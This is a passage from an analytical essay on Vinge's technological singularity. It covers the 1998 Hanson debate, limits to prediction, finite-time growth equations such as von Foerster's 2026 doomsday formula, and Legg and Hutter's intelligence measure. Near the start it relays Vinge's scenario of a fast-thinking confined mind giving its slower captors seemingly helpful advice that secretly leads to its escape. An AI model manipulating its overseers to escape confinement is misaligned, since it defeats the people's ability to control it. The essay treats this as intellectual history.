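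Vinge expected superhuman intelligence, runaway progress and the failure of our models to arrive together, because he thought the first would cause the other two. But each could occur without the others. If the gains from one superhuman machine to the next kept halving, progress would not run away. If engineers kept finding ways to run human-level minds faster, and those minds helped find the next speed-up, progress might run away even though the minds surpassed people only in speed. A large nuclear war would force people to discard most of their models of society without anyone becoming more intelligent.

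In 1998, Nick Bostrom asked what we should say if superintelligence arrived and progress became nearly vertical, but people could still predict what came next: that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Vinge replied that near-vertical progress was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. Runaway progress is therefore not essential to the singularity, but his reply leaves open whether unpredictability is. In the 2003 interview with Blaschke, Vinge said that creating beings smarter than people qualifies for the name "singularity" because the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side".

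### Weak and strong superhumanity

How much would be unknowable depends on the kind of superhuman mind. Vinge distinguishes weak superhumanity, a mind like a person's that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. He admits that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he asks, as a comparison, whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain one human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

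Vinge uses the weak kind to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He imagines a prisoner confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Five minutes for the captors would give the prisoner almost ten years to think of helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom. Vinge guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it about 57,000 years to think.

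People would struggle to keep up with a weakly superhuman mind, but they might still understand it. A laboratory of ordinary scientists running a million times faster would publish more than anyone could read, but a reader might understand any one of its papers. The claim that the world would pass beyond human understanding therefore depends mostly on strong superhumanity. Vinge agrees, and says that thinking about strong superhumanity gives us our best guesses about the world after the singularity.

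Vinge goes on to make some of those guesses. Minds would communicate far faster than speech allows, pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He calls these "essential features of strong superhumanity and the Singularity". He thinks our ideas of good and evil wouldn't fit such a world, because they assume separate, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. These guesses may all be wrong, but since he makes them and thinks some are better than others, he doesn't believe that people can know nothing about the world after a singularity.

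### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good and made central a point Good had mentioned only in passing, that the change would be unimaginable. He dropped Good's claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and argued instead that the singularity will come whether or not anyone wants it.

Vinge concludes that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. He thinks "progress toward the goal would continue" even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

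The word "goal" is odd here, because nobody in the argument is pursuing the singularity. The governments are terrified of it, and their competitors want only the next advantage. A company that automates its accounts to undercut a rival may bring superhuman intelligence slightly closer without intending to. If Vinge is right, a long series of such choices could lead to a singularity even if nobody sought it.

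This is a strong argument against a ban in one country, but a weaker one against a ban that every government wants. Governments that were all in deadly fear would have good reason to stop each other as well as themselves, so the "someone else" would have to be out of reach of them all. Whether such a group could exist depends on what the last steps require. Officials would struggle to find a hobbyist with a workstation, but could easily find a computing centre that used as much electricity as a city. Vinge doesn't discuss any real ban, and his one example of a law against thinking machines comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

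Another question is why anyone would take the final step for an advantage if they knew it would end the human era. Vinge doesn't answer this here, but he expects the event to surprise even the researchers who cause it, and imagines them protesting that they were only "tweaking some parameters". This suggests that people may keep going, even if they all fear the final step, because they can't tell which step it is.

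Vinge thinks people can still influence the singularity. He compares it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and says we are free to choose the starting conditions, though it may not be clear which nudge is right. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, reprinted in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he says foresight may help only if the change is slow. He thinks a hard takeoff would last a few hundred hours, whereas a soft one would take decades or longer and leave time to plan and experiment. The most nightmarish case he can think of is a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two countries.

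Vinge was also suspicious of the argument's appeal. When Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that the singularity was both good and close to inevitable, Vinge wanted to agree. But he pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true, though he added that they sometimes are.

### The 1998 debate

By then Vinge had made his strongest statement of the limit. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. The economist Robin Hanson wanted people to examine the idea critically, so he invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each of them. Good was invited but did not comment. In September 1998 the discussion moved to the Extropians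 mailing list, a forum on how technology might transform human life.

Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. This time, most of the critics accepted that it could be built but disputed the claim that nobody could know what would follow.

The programmer Hal Finney objected to the common argument that a superhuman mind would be to us as we are to insects, and that we could therefore understand nothing about it. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand us shows very little. A fair comparison would consider what insects have instead, which is simple built-in models of the world. These models guide a butterfly to flowers and away from predators, and they work fairly well on people. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, some of whom are trying to catch it. Lice and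 cockroaches have lived off us very successfully. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to following their thoughts.

Finney's argument refutes the claim that we could predict nothing, but it gives us less reason to trust the predictions we would most want to make. A butterfly that flees from large moving shapes will escape a child with a net, but its model of the world doesn't include insecticide. Our models might likewise work well for familiar dangers and miss new ones.

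Hanson tried to find out exactly what Vinge was claiming, and in a post on 7 September he said Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. They still disagreed about speed. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants, given a billion years, might create superhuman minds and a world we can barely picture. Vinge thought the minds would probably appear within decades and the strange world within a few years after that. Hanson wanted an argument for this timing, and the nearest thing he could find was an analogy. It was that natural selection tests ideas by trial and error in the real world, people test them much faster by imagining the results, and computers will run such tests faster still.

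Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. He could be right, but then the historical record offers little support for Vinge's timing either.

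The discussion kept moving to other people's versions of the singularity. In a post on 11 September, Hanson was still defending his attempt to keep the discussion to Vinge's version. Yudkowsky had accepted Vinge's picture as correct, but objected that nobody could debate it without adding a more specific model.

Vinge answered on 16 September by repeating two points from his written replies: the creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said this left completely open what the world would be like afterwards, and he ranked several scenarios by likelihood. The most likely was a very fast takeoff, followed by no singularity at all because people never learn to manage complicated software.

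Hanson gave up, writing that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He added that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed weren't part of the concept, and that Vinge wasn't willing to elaborate on or defend them.

Hanson's summary is a little unfair, because it leaves out the half of Vinge's answer that concerned understanding. But Hanson was right that the definition had lost most of its content. "Less understandable" doesn't specify how much less, and quantum mechanics was probably less understandable than steam engines. Three days later, Vinge tried to show that he expected a larger change, comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon" because people had adapted to earlier technological horizons and remained themselves.

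In his written replies, Vinge acknowledged that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that any mind with a human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way. He still intuitively favoured the strong version of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition. He still found the mild claim, that a world with such minds would be less knowable, very credible.

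By 2003, Vinge had dropped the mild claim and was again calling the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable". Vinge (2007) writes in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that it is as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

### Unpredictable by whom, about what and since when

In his various wordings, Vinge also conflates prediction with understanding. People can predict things they don't understand, as sailors predicted tides long before anyone could explain them, and Finney's insects also predict without understanding. People can also understand things they can't predict, such as the roll of a fair die. Most of Vinge's phrases are about understanding or imagining, so even if they are all true, useful predictions might still be possible.

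#### By whom

Vinge's limit applies to people who have not gone through the singularity. In the 1998 debate he agreed that someone who became superhuman would see a horizon that moves as they move, rather than a wall. If superhuman intelligence comes through amplification, different people will therefore meet the limit at different times, and some may never meet it. This fits Vinge's view that there are several routes to superhuman intelligence, but it means the limit no longer marks one date in history.

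#### About what

The usual argument for the limit is that predicting a more intelligent mind would take equal intelligence. If you could work out in advance what a superintelligence would invent, you could invent it yourself. The argument works for inventions but is much weaker for results. A weak chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger program, but can confidently predict that the program will win.

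Some predictions about a superintelligence don't depend on how intelligent it is. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in the 1998 discussion that the laws of physics and the mathematics of computation would limit any machine, however clever. If nothing can send signals faster than light, a superintelligence can't either. He also pointed out that predicting doesn't require certainty, only good reason to think some futures more likely than others.

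Economics might also remain useful for prediction. Hanson later wrote an article on the economics of the singularity, forecasting a break as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Vinge said it had "spectacular insights", though he thought that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part. It is hard to see how an article could have insights into something completely unknowable. Vinge's more modest view, that economic forecasts become less reliable as the minds involved become stranger, is easier to defend.

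#### Since when

People have never been good at predicting the distant future. A July 1998 post to the Extropians list observed that people in 1798 couldn't have predicted 1898, and people in 1898 couldn't have predicted 1998. If a singularity is whatever part of the future we can't predict, every generation has had one ahead of it and none has reached it.

Vinge's claim requires prediction to get suddenly worse. One could test this by holding the length of the forecast fixed. Suppose forecasters have for decades been right about 70% of the time on questions about the following year. Then superhuman intelligence arrives, and within two years they do no better than chance on questions of the same kind. That would be a limit to prediction that people could check and date. If accuracy fell only to 65%, Vinge's critics would be right that prediction had become only a little harder. He never proposed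 such a test, and it is unclear from his phrase "qualitatively less understandable" which result he expected.

### A future without the singularity

In his 2007 talk, Vinge tried to forecast what happens if the singularity never comes. His reason was that long-term planning makes little sense if the singularity does come, but could matter a great deal if it doesn't. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future.

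Vinge imagines an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which people never learn to write software that makes full use of their hardware. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, demand for better chips disappears, and manufacturers stop improving them. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity. Vinge had earlier proposed a half-serious law, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, which holds that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under this law, two successive thousandfold improvements in hardware would each improve the software by the same amount. In the 2003 notes, Vinge called this kind of failure the strongest argument against a singularity.

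Looking further ahead, Vinge sketches a return to nuclear confrontation, a long golden age, and a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He thinks the cycle is more plausible than the golden age. But he admits that "Who knows?" has been a frequent catchphrase of the talk, and he applies it to some of the most serious questions, such as how fast humanity could recover from a catastrophe. None of these futures includes superhuman minds, yet he still can't say which to expect. This weakens the contrast he needs between futures with and without superhuman intelligence, because the long-term future is hard to predict in both cases, even if superhuman intelligence might make it harder.

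The talk more successfully describes what failure would look like, and by that standard the Age of Failed Dreams has not arrived, because hardware has kept improving. In 1998, Vinge had also suggested that a singularity would probably be on the way if developers of the most powerful systems turned from conventional engineering to unpredictable methods that resembled biology. Developers now train the leading AI systems, which are artificial neural networks, instead of writing out their rules by hand. Vinge guessed correctly how people would build such systems, but that doesn't show that a runaway will follow.

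### The 2030 window in December 2026

Vinge's window, which he still thought reasonable in 2003, has about four years left. He was less cautious in the abstract of the 1993 paper than in the body, and wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in March 2023 without the human era ending.

Whether the singularity has already happened depends on which of Vinge's definitions we use. The 1993 definition requires greater than human intelligence but doesn't specify at what. AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and someone could argue that this is enough. The 2007 definition requires creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and mathematics covers only some of those dimensions.

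Vinge's limit to prediction, like the stricter definition, suggests that a singularity had not begun when Stripe told its investors it had. By Vinge's account, people's models of the world should stop working once a singularity begins, but Stripe's managers were apparently still able to plan.

At the end of 2030, and for some years after, people may still disagree about whether Vinge was right. A hard takeoff would leave little doubt, though people might not survive it. But Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) allows that a soft takeoff would take years and that even its beginning and end may be debatable.

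## Growth that becomes infinite on a date

Vinge said he had never meant that anything becomes infinite. Other writers have meant this, at least on paper. Their version of the singularity is the most definite, because a growth formula that reaches infinity also gives the date when it does. One such formula, from 1960, gave 13 November 2026.

### One equation and three kinds of growth

Let I stand for whatever is growing, such as intelligence, computing speed or the number of people. The simplest equation that allows a runaway is

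dI/dt = k·I^p

The left side is how fast I grows. On the right, k is a positive constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly growth depends on the size of I. If p is 0, I grows by the same amount every year. If p is 1, doubling I makes it grow twice as fast, as with money at a fixed rate of interest. If p is 2, doubling I makes it grow four times as fast.

To solve the equation, put everything involving I on one side, I^(−p) dI = k dt, and integrate from a starting value I₀ at time zero. Unless p is exactly 1, the result is

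I^(1−p) = I₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t

When p is below 1, I grows as a power of time. With p = ½, for example, I = (√I₀ + kt/2)². I keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

When p equals 1, the integral gives a logarithm instead, and the result is exponential growth, I = I₀·e^(kt). A quantity that doubles every year is 1,024 times its original size after ten years and about a million times after twenty, but the formula gives a finite value for every future year.

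When p is above 1, the exponent 1−p is negative, and it helps to write the solution upside down:

1/I^(p−1) = 1/I₀^(p−1) − (p−1)·k·t

The right side starts above zero and falls steadily. As it approaches zero, I grows beyond any limit. Setting the right side to zero gives the date:

t* = I₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

This is a finite-time singularity. Such growth is called hyperbolic because the curve for p = 2 is a hyperbola, the same shape as 1/x. In the table, I₀ is 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so every curve starts out growing at 10% a year.

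| p | Size after 9 years | A thousandfold after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 612 years | never |
| 1 | 2.5 | 69 years | never |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 50 years | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 19.4 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 10 | 9.99 years | 10 years |

After nine years, the curves for p = 1 and p = 1.1 are only about 4% apart, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. But the p = 1.1 curve becomes infinite after 100 years, while the other never does. Lowering p to 1.05 would double that time to 200 years. Anyone who predicts the date from a short record is therefore claiming to know p very precisely.

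The choice of scale is a serious problem for claims that intelligence grows exponentially, but it matters less for claims that intelligence becomes infinite on a certain date. A chess program's odds of winning can rise exponentially while its rating rises in a straight line. But if the odds became infinite on a certain date, the rating would become infinite on the same date. Only a scale with a maximum, such as an exam marked out of 100, would not show this.

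### Doublings that add up to four years

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI research its name, applied this kind of growth to machines in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). In his model, how fast computing gets cheaper depends on how much research goes into it. Once machines can do the research, cheaper computing means more researchers, who make computing get cheaper faster. The equations reach what Solomonoff called an "infinity point". He remarked that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he didn't take this one literally.

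Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, gave a shorter version in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). Suppose engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and machines that think at human speed take over from them. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months. The total is

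2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the total approaches four years but never exceeds it. An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits into the four years.

This is the p = 2 case. Speed counts twice, because each doubling builds on the last and because faster machines finish their work sooner. The exact date depends on when the machines move onto better hardware, which the argument leaves out. If they did so continuously, instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, speed would become infinite after about 2.9 years.

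The tenth doubling in the series takes about a day and a half, the twentieth two minutes, and the thirtieth about an eighth of a second. Long before doublings became that short, the time needed to manufacture chips would limit the pace. If each doubling also required three months in a factory, which faster thinking couldn't shorten, the total time would grow without limit as the doublings continued, and there would be no date at which speed became infinite. Twenty doublings would still take only nine years, though, and would make the machines a million times faster, so most of what people find alarming about the singularity would remain.

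### Bostrom's eighteen months

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the growth of intelligence as effort divided by recalcitrance (resistance to improvement). From this formula he derives a curve that becomes infinite eighteen months after an AI system begins to contribute as much to its own improvement as everyone else combined.

The curve needs an assumption about each. For recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that it falls in proportion as the system improves, so that it equals 1/I. Constant effort c from outside then produces growth of c·I, which is exponential, and he sets c so that the system doubles every eighteen months. For effort, he supposes that the system adds an amount equal to its own intelligence. The total effort is c + I, and

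dI/dt = (c + I)·I

If t is the number of months since I equalled c, the solution is I/(c + I) = 2^(t/18 − 1). The left side is one half at the start and would have to equal 1 at eighteen months, which is impossible for any finite I. After nine months the system is 2.4 times as intelligent as at the start, after fifteen months 8 times, and after seventeen months 25 times. Bostrom accepts that the assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner.

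Thorstad objects that chip research needed eighteen times the effort to sustain Moore's law, but in this equation the extra effort only delays the date when growth becomes infinite. With a doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, chips improved about three-million-fold. Bostrom measures recalcitrance by the effort needed for each unit of improvement, which fell enormously even though each doubling became harder. Including the eighteenfold rise in the equation reduces p from 2 to about 1.8 in the late stage, when the system does nearly all the work.

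The assumption about the system's own effort is more fragile. Bostrom supposes that doubling the system's capacity doubles its contribution to research. If a system with a thousand times the capacity were only twice as useful a researcher, p would fall to about 0.9 and capacity would never become infinite. The eighteen months depend heavily on how capacity translates into research, which Moore's law does not describe.

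### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The formula was precise and the date it gave for infinite population has passed, so the prediction can be tested. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

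The three colleagues began with a reason to expect hyperbolic growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as the bottle fills. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at protecting and feeding itself. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people. When they fitted the equation to the data, the exponent p came out at about 2.01, and the number of people N in year t was

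N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, a close fit for nearly two thousand years of patchy records. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining, as in Yudkowsky's series. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

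The date had a stated error of 5.5 years either way. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was chosen as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, so either the birthday matched by coincidence or someone adjusted the second decimal place.

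#### When the curve failed

The table compares the formula's value at the middle of each year with the actual population. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the years in which the population reached one, two, four and eight billion, and Gibbs gives the figure for 1960.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1926 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
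| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |

For decades after 1960, world population was larger than the formula predicted. The cybernetician Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes his own 1987 article, whose title describes world population as "still ahead of schedule". *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, finds that population was still above the prediction in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to decline around 1993.

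The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the total did. As Shendruk notes, it peaked in the 1960s. The formula required growth of about 1.5% a year in 1960, nearly 3% in 1993 and more than 20% in 2022. But by Hart's dates, the population doubled from two billion to four in 48 years and from four to eight in another 48, growing by an average of about 1.4% a year in both periods. Hyperbolic growth had ended by the 1970s, and the total stayed close to the curve for another twenty years only because it had started ahead of it.

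The forecast's stated error measured how well the data fixed the date if the equation was right, so it didn't cover the possibility that the equation would stop applying. Hart reports that the population will probably peak at about 10.3 billion towards the end of the century, so the forecast won't come true by 2032 either.

As another reason for confidence, von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The calculation tests only whether the same hyperbola kept fitting the past, so the shrinking error doesn't show that the method was getting closer to the truth. All three monarchs lived before the trend broke. Von Foerster's team also ran the formula backwards, for fun, and got a population of one about 200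 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

#### What the paper was for

The paper was partly a joke, but people still disagree about how much of one. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) considers whether it was a warning, a satire of fears about overpopulation or a mathematical trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and always defended the paper in print as if it were entirely serious. His archive shows that the famous line about our great-great-grandchildren being "squeezed to death" originally had them choking. It also shows that he wrote a withering reply to a critical letter before learning that the letter was a joke too.

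Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and asked him about the paper, gives a more definite answer. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he says that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to rely on a model whose rules never change, and to urge people to limit population growth before natural limits did. Rocha was responding to Javier Birchenall's 2026 retrospective in *Science*, which had also published the original paper. By Rocha's account, Birchenall credits the model's originality and describes its early success and ultimate failure, but misses the humour. The way things turned out may have affected Rocha's memory of what von Foerster told him.

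The paper's last section supports Rocha on the main point. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. This would require halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to just over two children. Hart reports that births have since fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people a year, and that women now have 2.2 children on average, down from five. Cohen's complaint that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which proposed smaller families.

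The subtitle also makes the claim conditional: the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the past two thousand years. In 1962, the three colleagues published a reply to their critics whose title contrasted "projections" with "forecasts". The doomsday date was much better as a projection, which works out what follows if a trend continues, than as a forecast, which adds that the trend will continue.

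#### The same loop with machines in it

The blogger Scott Alexander connected this history to AI in an essay available as an SSC Podcast episode (2019). For most of history, he argues, more people produced more ideas, which led to more food, which supported more people. This loop broke around 1960 because people stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, since a richer economy can build more machines, and those machines can produce ideas.

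This is a good reason not to treat the failure of the 1960 curve as evidence that hyperbolic growth can never return. It also shows that, for such growth to return, factories would have to turn wealth into machine researchers as reliably as more food once led to a larger population, and that loop would have to last longer than the old one did.

### Why exponential curves contain no singularity

Unlike von Foerster's curve, Kurzweil's curves don't become infinite on any date. They show exponential growth, the p = 1 case, which Kurzweil agrees stays finite. A graph can make this hard to believe. If something doubles every year from 2005 to 2045, an ordinary graph of it looks flat until the late 2030s and then shoots upwards. If the graph stops at 2025, the same curve looks flat only until the late 2010s. The sharp bend, which Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, is always near the right-hand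 edge because the vertical axis has to fit the last value, so its date depends on where the graph ends rather than on any event in the world.

Kurzweil has also argued that the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially. This is faster, but still not fast enough. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The doublings keep getting shorter, yet

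1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …

eventually exceeds any number. Ten doublings take just under three years, a hundred take about five, and a thousand take seven and a half. The total never settles at a date, as it does when each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rising growth rate therefore isn't enough for a finite-time singularity. The doubling times have to shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total.

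A formula can stay finite and still give physically absurd results. In this example, a quantity starting at one would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe after just over six years. Pointing out that Kurzweil's curves stay finite corrects the mathematics but doesn't show that they are realistic.

### The economists' versions

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this distinction to classify growth explosions in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

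They show how automation could produce either. Type I can occur if machines do every task involved in making goods, including more machines, while technology improves at a steady pace. People reinvest part of the output in machines, and better technology makes each machine more productive, so the machines multiply faster every year. For Type II, machines also have to do the research that improves the technology. More machines then produce better technology, which helps produce more machines.

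This second loop reaches infinity only if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. In a simple version of the model, capital accounts for a third of output and a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. Output then becomes infinite if each 1% improvement in technology reduces the productivity of further research by less than 1.5%. So the singularity can still happen even if ideas get considerably harder to find.

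Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For computer chips, a 1% improvement reduced research productivity by about 0.2%, which is comfortably within the condition for an infinity. For the American economy as a whole, the reduction was about 3.1%, which is far outside it. The whole-economy figure is more relevant to this model, because people also need goods such as food and housing. But it comes from research by people, and nobody knows whether automated research would follow the same pattern.

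Aghion and his colleagues also note that the loop could stop if some essential task can't be automated and abundant machines can't make up for it. That task would increasingly hold back everything else, and the growth rate could level off even though most of the economy is fully automated. The factory delay in Yudkowsky's series, which limits growth to one doubling every three months, is the same kind of obstacle. Either obstacle can prevent a Type I explosion as well as a Type II.

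#### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data. In his model, if computers and software can easily replace labour, then as computing gets cheaper, the share of income that goes to owners of capital should rise towards 100% and growth should accelerate. Output stays finite at every date, so this is closer to a Type I singularity.

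Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity, including accelerating productivity growth, a faster fall in the prices of capital goods, and growth in capital relative to output. Most were absent. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software within capital were both rising, but slowly enough that he put a singularity roughly a century away at the earliest. The revised version, published in 2021, also concluded that the singularity was not near.

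The results are good evidence that ordinary computers had not already started a runaway. They are weaker evidence about AI that does research, partly because Nordhaus's data end before such systems existed. The tests are also designed to detect a gradual approach to a singularity. In Yudkowsky's version, computers double in speed every two years until machines take over the design work. If Nordhaus had run his tests the day before that takeover, they would have shown no sign of a runaway, although the formula would have reached infinity four years later.

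### A spinning coin

Equations for ordinary things can produce infinite values. When a coin spins down on a table, it wobbles faster and faster as it tilts towards the surface. The mathematician Keith Moffatt showed in a 2000 paper in *Nature*, *Euler's disk and its finite-time singularity*, that a simple equation for the coin makes the rate of wobble infinite after a finite time. The real coin's wobble never becomes infinite, but the coin shudders and stops at very nearly the time the equation gives.

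World population's growth rate began to fall about sixty years before the date, without any such shudder, for reasons that the equation left out. Neither equation could hold all the way to its singularity, so something had to change by then at the latest. To learn what would change, someone had to study families in the case of population, and friction and air in the other.

If an equation for machine intelligence reached infinity on a certain date, the equation would likewise have to fail by that date, but this would not show how intelligent the machines would be by then. In the p = 2 row of the first table, the quantity triples in under seven years and reaches a thousand times its starting size less than four days before it becomes infinite. The date would be a poor prediction if growth stopped at three times the human level, but almost exactly right if growth stopped at a thousand times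 that level, and few people would then care that intelligence never became infinite.

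## What is supposed to grow and whether it can be measured

A growth equation needs a measurable quantity. Population is measurable because we can count people, but intelligence has no comparable unit, so it is unclear what people are multiplying when they say that a machine will be a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

### Rankings and ratios

Suppose everyone agreed that a dog is more intelligent than a worm, an average person more intelligent than a dog, and John von Neumann more intelligent than an average person. We could number the four 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 1, 10, 500 and 501, and both numberings would fit the ranking. Von Neumann would be a third more intelligent than the average person by the first numbering, but barely more intelligent by the second. The ranking alone gives no reason to prefer either.

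IQ scores can't measure this growth, because they show how far someone is from the average for people of the same age. A person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70, and a machine with an IQ of 100,000 would be impossible to interpret. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that researchers often discuss which abilities should count as intelligence but rarely discuss how to assign numbers to them. Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires an answer to both questions, because "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning if intelligence can only be ranked.

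### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent, which can be a person, a machine or anything else that chooses actions. μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be chess, or a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and the definition includes only environments where this total can't exceed 1. Σ means we add up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate.

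K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 50 has less than a quadrillionth. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily because intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but a test-taker who answered 58 would be marked wrong.

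The definition gives sensible rankings in simple cases. IBM's Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that learns which actions usually bring rewards does better, because it can make some progress almost anywhere. But no computer can calculate the score exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program for everything. Legg and Hutter offer a definition and leave practical tests for later. They don't know how people would score, but suspect the score might not be very high, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

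The scale also has a maximum, because the weights add up to no more than 1, and so does the reward in each environment. Every score therefore lies between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. If people scored 0.2, no machine could score more than five times as high.

At face value this rules out an intelligence explosion, as Hutter acknowledged in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He gives the example of a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, where children can learn the perfect strategy and no amount of computing power will produce a better player. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take so much computing that players can only approach it.

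Rescaling a score can remove its maximum. If I is a score between 0 and 1, then 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. On this new scale, the score of a chess program that improved steadily until it was perfect would reach infinity on a particular date. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because the last small improvement is still small, but he notes that a tiny advantage can decide who wins, as in a sprint.

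Good's argument needs only a lot of room above the human level, so the maximum doesn't disprove it. But the maximum does mean that whether intelligence can grow without limit depends partly on a choice of numbers. Hutter doubts that people are near the top of the scale but says he can't rule it out.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

Hutter also distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a society of simulated people runs on a computer that keeps getting faster, and their minds and surroundings speed up together, they notice no change inside the simulation. Those who look out at the real world see it slow down. If the computer's speed became infinite on a certain date, the simulated people could live through an endless future before that date without any of them becoming more intelligent.

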